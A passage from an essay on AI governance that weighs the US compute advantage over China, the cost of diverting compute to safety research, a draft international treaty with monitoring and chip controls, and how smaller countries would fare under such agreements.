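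More compute lets researchers run more experiments and more AI assistants, though with diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. Gan's assumption that research speed grows with the square root of compute gives a similar figure of 1.87.

If the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and China uses half of its unit for research, the United States could match that half unit and have 8.5 units left, 17 times what China has left. The United States could instead do twice as much research as China and still have eight units for other purposes, including safety research and security.

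Parrack adds that going slower might not delay companies much. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. If research compute quadruples every year, giving up 5 percent of it sets a company back about two weeks. Safety research that prevented a single two-week stoppage would make up for that.

Parrack considers three ways the compute argument could fail: China might pool its compute while American companies compete, export controls might break down, or the United States might accidentally fall behind. Pooling is a serious concern because a single Chinese project could then rival the largest American lab. If the United States and China held all the world's compute in a ratio of nine to one, China would have 10 percent, roughly what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The other American labs' chips would help only if those labs cooperated. Weaker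 export controls would reduce the ratio.

Better algorithms could also offset the advantage. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a ninefold advantage equals two years of progress in algorithms, provided that China doesn't obtain the same algorithms. At a fivefold rate, it equals about 16 months. These figures are optimistic because American companies have poor security, though a slower pace would give the companies time to improve it.

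Estimates of how long a complete American halt could last are shorter. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, while the AI Futures Project estimates about a year. Parrack's argument therefore supports slower research more than a long halt by one country.

It gives even stronger support to paying for safety research. If a 5 percent minimum applied to every American AI chip, and the chips set aside contributed nothing to competition, the ratio would fall only from 9 to 8.55. With a 25 percent minimum, it would fall to 6.75. A 1 percent chip levy would have a smaller effect than either.

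### What China and smaller countries would want

China has some reasons to accept an agreement. Astral Codex Ten argues that its leaders share many American worries about AI and are currently losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them. The draft treaty would give China the same veto as the United States, despite China having far less compute. Sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved, which would largely end the American export controls.

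The treaty would require major concessions, however. China would have to open its data centres and chip factories to foreign monitoring. The treaty would also ban research on more efficient AI chips and on better ways to make them, just as China is trying to build its own chip industry. Purchases of advanced chipmaking equipment would need American consent. China might fear that the agreement would lock in its disadvantage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that Americans might object to it for giving away their lead.

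In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, called for a global AI cooperation organisation and promised to share China's experience with developing countries. A joint research fund would fit these proposals much more easily than foreign inspections would. The fund could begin with work that gives neither side an obvious military advantage, such as methods for testing whether a model is deceiving its users.

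Countries with little compute would give up less under either agreement, but they would have little say. Under Plan A, they would follow the rules in return for access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth, with something close to observer status. Under the draft treaty, they would not have to contribute to the regular budget unless they joined the council, and they could buy chips that non-members could not. But the council could amend the treaty without their votes. A country that withdrew would have to give up or disable its large clusters, and members could use force against it if it tried to build superintelligence.

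A tax levied where the chips are would give most of these countries almost nothing, and a tax levied where companies are based would give them even less. They would do better with a tax on local customers or a fixed share of a common fund. The first round of the Alignment Project suggests that a share might need to be fixed in advance. Researchers in 42 countries applied, and at least 34 of those countries won nothing.
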